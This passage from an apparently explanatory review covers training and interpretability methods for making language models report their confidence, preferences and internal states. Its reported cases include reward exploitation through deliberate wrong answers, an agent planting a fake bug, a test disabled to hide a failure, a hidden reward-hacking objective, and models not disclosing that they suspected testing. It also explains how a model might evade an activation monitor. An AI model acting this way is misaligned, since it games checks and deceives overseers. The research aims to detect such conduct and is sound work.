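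The J-lens can find only concepts that have a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". It also gives an unordered collection of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all be present without any indication of how the model has connected them. With a designed workspace, engineers would at least know where to find all the content that modules share, and could train a reporting module on it directly. But every exchange between modules would have to pass through that workspace, because He and Wu's networks largely ignored theirs when one module could find the answer without it.

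A designer could also make a few important decisions, such as whether to send an email or overrule a tool, depend on the explicit workspace. The system's account of those decisions would then be more likely to describe what actually caused them.

An extra workspace would not have made Opus 4.5 mention that it thought the search results were fake, since that information was already available for it to report. Training is a more direct way to fix that kind of omission, and Gurnee and colleagues have changed what enters the J-space by training alone.

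For self-assessment, models may lack a good monitor that writes into the workspace they already have. A designer could train a small network to predict a model's errors from activations in its early layers, where ambiguity is still present, and add the network's output to the J-space along the direction for a word such as "unsure". Comparing the stated confidence of this model, an unmodified copy, and a copy with an added workspace but no monitor would show which change was worth making. All three would need the same training on right and wrong answers.

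## Training and outside readers as rivals to new architecture

A developer can train a model to report on itself more reliably without changing its architecture, or can read the model's activations with a separate tool instead of asking it. Researchers have tried both approaches on large language models, but they have tested most workspaces and monitors only in small networks.

Training and outside readers both run into problems that choice blindness experiments also revealed in people. Some participants noticed that their choice had been swapped and said nothing. They lacked candour, which for an AI system means reporting relevant information it has access to. Others explained a choice they had not made, and their explanations were worded like good reports but lacked grounding.

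### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. For reasoning tasks, developers usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then scores the same as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. Models trained this way tend to become overconfident.

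A proper scoring rule fixes the incentive. It scores stated confidence in such a way that the best average score comes from stating the actual chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, their reward is

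$$R = y - (q - y)^2 .$$

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right. Its average Brier penalty is

- 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if it states 70%
- 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27 if it states 95%.

The separate point for a right answer is essential. With the penalty alone, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With the point included, a model that has a chance $p$ of being right and says so scores $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. That is 0.49 at 70%, compared with 0 for a deliberate mistake, so the model scores highest by answering as well as possible.

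Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models exploit badly designed rewards. When they trained a model of 3 billion parameters on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero. When they doubled the penalty but kept the point for a right answer, failing deliberately earned a model more reward on average whenever its chance of being right was below 50%. On one set of questions, accuracy fell by 16% on the easy ones and 54% on the hard ones, compared with a model rewarded only for right answers. By the end of training, models under such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the same point and an undoubled penalty, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training.

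*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula in a different way. It starts with a model that should answer only when its confidence passes some threshold, then averages the reward over every possible threshold. The formula therefore suits a developer who doesn't know how cautious each user needs the model to be. Among other training methods, *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier score directly to the probabilities of the tokens that express confidence, and *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states in its reasoning.

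### How trained confidence compares with outside judges

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They compared its stated confidence with several ways of judging the answers of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. One method used a linear probe to estimate the chance of a right answer from that model's final-layer activations. Another used a classifier, a separate language model trained to estimate this chance from the question and the written solution. The table shows type-2 AUROC (higher is better) and calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better). "Other tasks" are six question sets the models had not trained on.

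| Source of the confidence | AUROC, training task | Calibration error, training task | AUROC, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary model, linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary model, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary model, probability of its answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
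| Model trained with the Brier reward, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The new reward lowered accuracy only slightly (62.1% against 63.0%), and the model needed no new parts. With this reward, the model's confidence was better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar tasks, though, its confidence was still off by 21 percentage points on average. The probabilities of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on the training task, but they were far too high.

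The probe's poor result is surprising, because in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The probe here read only the last layer, and one that read earlier layers might have done better. Even so, a new monitor now has to beat both a plain confidence output and an ordinary model trained to state its confidence.

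A model can give good confidence estimates without inspecting an internal state. Damani and colleagues had removed some of the paragraphs containing the answers, and any careful reader could notice that a fact was missing. The classifier saw only text, yet on the training task its AUROC was just 0.03 lower than the trained model's. The larger gap on other tasks may mean that the trained model was using something internal. Damani and colleagues also suggest that writing about its uncertainty before giving a number may have helped the model. For a user who wants to know when to trust an answer, the source of the estimate matters less than whether the estimate still works on new questions.

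### Teaching models to describe how they choose

Reports about why a model chose something are harder to train than reports of confidence, because researchers need to know the real reason. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) solved this by giving models known reasons for their choices.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary clients. One client, Macbeth, always chose between condos that differed in five features, such as ceiling height. For each client, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and +100 and trained the models on 50 choices that followed those weights without stating them. They then used thousands of new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, and separately asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature.

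Before any training in reporting, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 in one model and 0.50 in the other. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the clients, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best correlation anyone has found in people is about 0.80.

The more important result is that training in reporting also improved the models' reports of preferences they had not been trained to have. The models chose for 100 new clients, using only their own assumptions about what each client would want. The training raised the correlation between the preferences they reported and those reflected in their choices from 0.46 to 0.71 in the larger model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller one. The experiments did not test whether the skill carries over to a different kind of process.

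Part of the gain may have more ordinary explanations. The training reports contained negative weights and used the whole scale, so the models may have learned what a good answer looks like. For the new clients, common sense about what people want could also produce a fairly accurate report. Two further tests would help. One is to ask an outside model with the same training to guess the weights. The other is to retrain the models to choose by new weights for Macbeth, without training them on any new reports, and see whether their reports about Macbeth change. If the models had learned the old description as a separate fact, their reports would stay the same.

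*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gives some support to the idea that a model has an advantage in describing itself. It examines features, recurring patterns in a model's activity that researchers have labelled with short descriptions. After fine-tuning on some of these descriptions, models could describe features they had not trained on, and the study attributes this ability to privileged access. But these descriptions cover what a pattern usually represents, and a model could know this without knowing how it reached a particular answer.

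### Teaching models to notice injected states

Researchers can also train models to report the content of their internal states, using concept injection to supply the examples. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to say whether a concept had been injected and, if so, to name it. In a quarter of the examples, the prompt hinted at a different concept from the injected one, and an eighth used random noise, which the models had to ignore.

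On 121 concepts absent from training, the best model's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%. It named the right concept on 71.2% of trials and gave no false alarms when there was no injection. In a separate test, another model ignored random noise 94% of the time, so it had not simply learned to react to any large disturbance.

But the skill was narrow. Rivera and Africa calculated patterns for the same concepts in ten other ways and adjusted them to the same strength. The model usually detected patterns that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training patterns, but its detection rate fell to between 0% and 9% for those that pointed in a very different direction. This result fits Singh and colleagues' warning that fine-tuning may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity.

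Training also damaged other abilities, most of all in Gemma 2 9B, whose scores fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a test of general knowledge and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics. Detecting an injection didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers injected patterns that favoured a particular wrong answer, Gemma gave that answer 39.6% of the time after training, up from 14.1%. Part of the rise occurred because strong injections often made the untrained models produce garbled text, which doesn't count as the targeted answer.

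These models report a disturbance without correcting for it, unlike the typists who correct an error they can't report. Rivera and Africa think the signal behind the report does not feed back into the processing that chooses the answer. A workspace might help by making the signal available to the parts that choose answers as well as to the parts that report, but the parts that choose answers would still have to learn to use it.

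Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, used a task that a model can't solve just by tending to say "yes". They showed a model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked it which one. Training raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 9.6%, about what guessing would give, to 60.6%. Training on random noise instead of real concepts raised it only to 14.9%.

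Hahami and colleagues also tested the trained model on a new task, identifying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which they describe as generalisation. But guessing would give 50%, so training mostly removed the untrained model's tendency to pick the weaker injection. At the best layer and strength, the trained model was always right, though larger models also reached 100% at their best settings without any training. The average is the better guide to how far the skill carries over, because in practice nobody knows beforehand which layer will matter.

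### When the information is there but the words are missing

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) separates what training adds from what a model already has. The researchers injected an activation pattern for pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour, and they could still decode it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Without that training, none of their ways of asking, including asking while the pattern was active, produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

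In this case the information had already reached the right place, but the model had not learned to connect the state with the words for it. A workspace would have delivered the pattern to a part of the model that still had not learned to report it. Training taught the model to make this connection, but only for a state that the researchers knew about and had chosen to train.

Ordinary training can also create such connections by accident. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the circuit that detects injected concepts comes from training on better and worse replies, although that training did not reward introspection.

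### Training what a model would say if asked

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a different kind of training, called counterfactual reflection training, which aims to change what a model thinks silently. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with the concepts in its J-space, which are the ones it is ready to put into words, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it reasons there, even if nobody asks it to say anything.

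The researchers took ten thousand tasks from the environments in which Anthropic trains its models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and cut it off at a random point. Some of the unfinished tasks already contained misconduct, while others only offered an opportunity for it. The researchers then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get a good answer, they gave the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and told it to apply the relevant ones in its own words. In one unfinished task, the model had disabled part of a program to silence a failing test, and its answer described this as deceptive.

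Before training, they deleted the principles and kept only the task, the question and the reflection. They trained the model to produce only the reflection, so no example showed it completing a task honestly. In the later tests, they never asked it to reflect.

The first test used 27 long records in which an agent had looked for software bugs, found none and planted a fake one. The model had to take over and write a progress summary. Another language model scored each summary from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The second test used 100 role-plays in which hidden instructions told the model to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to win more work. In this test, a score of 0 meant that the model refused to follow the instructions and told the user about them.

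| | Summaries of faked bugs | Role-plays with hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, ethical concepts removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, ethical concepts removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared far more often in the J-space while the model read the test material. For the last two rows of the table, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space directions for such words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second.

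In the first test, removing the concepts undid nearly all the improvement and left the untrained model unaffected. This is strong evidence that the training worked by changing which concepts were active in the model. The second result is harder to interpret because removing the concepts also made the untrained model more deceptive, so they were already contributing to its honesty. The gap between the trained and untrained models was 0.33 before the removal and 0.25 after it, so most of the benefit in this test must come from something else.

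The method made the model more candid without new architecture. The improvement also appeared when the model was not giving the trained reflections, so the model had learned more than a form of words. But the tests measured honesty about things written in the transcript, where any reader could see that the bug was fake. The tests don't show that the model became more accurate about its own internal states. Another useful experiment would be to train on the same reflections attached to unrelated tasks. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from reading a great deal about honesty rather than from reflecting on each situation.

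### Reading activations without asking the model

An outside reader doesn't rely on the model's own reports, so it avoids the question of whether they are candid. Linear probes are the readers that need the least computation, but each one tests for a single property that a researcher has specified in advance. A probe may also detect information that the model never uses. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task). The company presents them as efficient enough to detect cheating in real time.

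The J-lens doesn't need a separate probe for each concept, and it can show things a model has learned to hide. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a model that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its replies, such as a bias towards recipes with chocolate, and to conceal this. At the start of the model's replies, "reward" and "bias" repeatedly ranked among the 25 strongest words in the J-lens, whether the prompt concerned arithmetic, banana bread or the model itself. The words never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick these two words out of a list that mostly contained "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

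Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which filters out noisy parts of the calculation. In their tests it found the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but it still produces only a list of words.

Natural language autoencoders produce whole descriptions. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts it, the company's earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a text description. The other sees only the description and learns to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the activation, training reduces the error

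$$\lVert \text{rebuild}(\text{describe}(h)) - h \rVert^2 .$$

The activation has to pass through words, so the description must contain enough information to recover it.

That doesn't make the description true. The global latent workspace of VanRullen and Kanai has the same weakness, since translating a representation into another format and back can recover the original even when the translations are wrong. Two copies of a language model could likewise learn to use misleading phrases that happen to identify the right activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful descriptions, but they found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied.

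Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. Automated auditors that used the method also did better than those without it at investigating a model deliberately made to misbehave.

Such tools are becoming more important because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what it does. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also says that tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*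 (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

### Costs, coverage and typical failures

| Route | Accuracy so far | Cost | What it covers | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stated confidence | Good on familiar tasks, fair on new ones | A changed reward | Answers that someone can mark | Deliberate mistakes if the reward is badly designed |
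| Training reports of preferences | Correlations of about 0.7 | Examples with known weights | Choices between options | A memorised description that no longer fits |
| Training reports of injections | Up to 95.5% detection | Some loss of other abilities, severe in one model | Patterns like those in training | Misses unfamiliar patterns |
| Linear probes | Mixed for confidence | Very low, once someone has labelled examples | One chosen property each | Finds information the model doesn't use |
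| Activation-to-text tools | Useful in audits, not yet dependable | Training and running further large models | Almost anything in the activations | Plausible but false descriptions |
| A new workspace or monitor | Measured only in small agents | A redesigned and retrained system | Whatever passes through it | The trained system ignores it |

Training is the obvious first choice for improving reports of confidence, because it takes few resources and anyone with an answer key can check the result. The case for new architecture is stronger for reports on content and process, where training works only for states that researchers can identify and label. Tools that translate activations into text cover the widest range of states, but checking their descriptions requires a second method, and the model's own report is seldom reliable enough to be that method.

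### Which problem an architecture could fix

Architecture can't make a model candid. Claude Opus 4.5 already had the relevant concepts in its J-space when it failed to mention the fake search results. Similarly, in an audit of Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one, and "panic" and "fake" appeared in the J-lens before its text mentioned deception. In both cases, whether the information reached the user depended on what training had made the model likely to say.

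A designer could add a separate reporting module that never talks to users and is trained only to be accurate. That could work, but because of the module's training. If the developer later trained the entire system to please its users, the module could learn to leave out whatever they disliked. To remain accurate, it would have to be excluded from that training, which would make it much like an activation-to-text tool, which also uses a copy of the model to describe activations.

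Architecture can do more to ground reports in a system's actual states. A language model explaining how it did an addition can draw on textbook explanations and the question itself, so training it on correct reports may only teach it to guess them from the text. A designer can remove one of these sources by letting the reporting module read the workspace but not the conversation. If the workspace holds the actual steps, describing them is then the easiest way to get the reward. But the module could still draw on textbook explanations, and the workspace might contain a copy of the question. Training examples should therefore include states that the text can't predict, such as random preferences and injected concepts, and tests should replace a step and check that the report changes.

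To make a model more candid, a developer can use a reader of its activations to catch omissions in its reports and then train it to disclose more, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Rewarding the model directly when the reader finds no omissions would be risky. The model could learn to keep telltale words out of the activations that the reader examines while behaving as before, and its reports and the reader's output would then agree but both be wrong. Plunkett and colleagues mention a similar worry that training on written reasoning could encourage deception.
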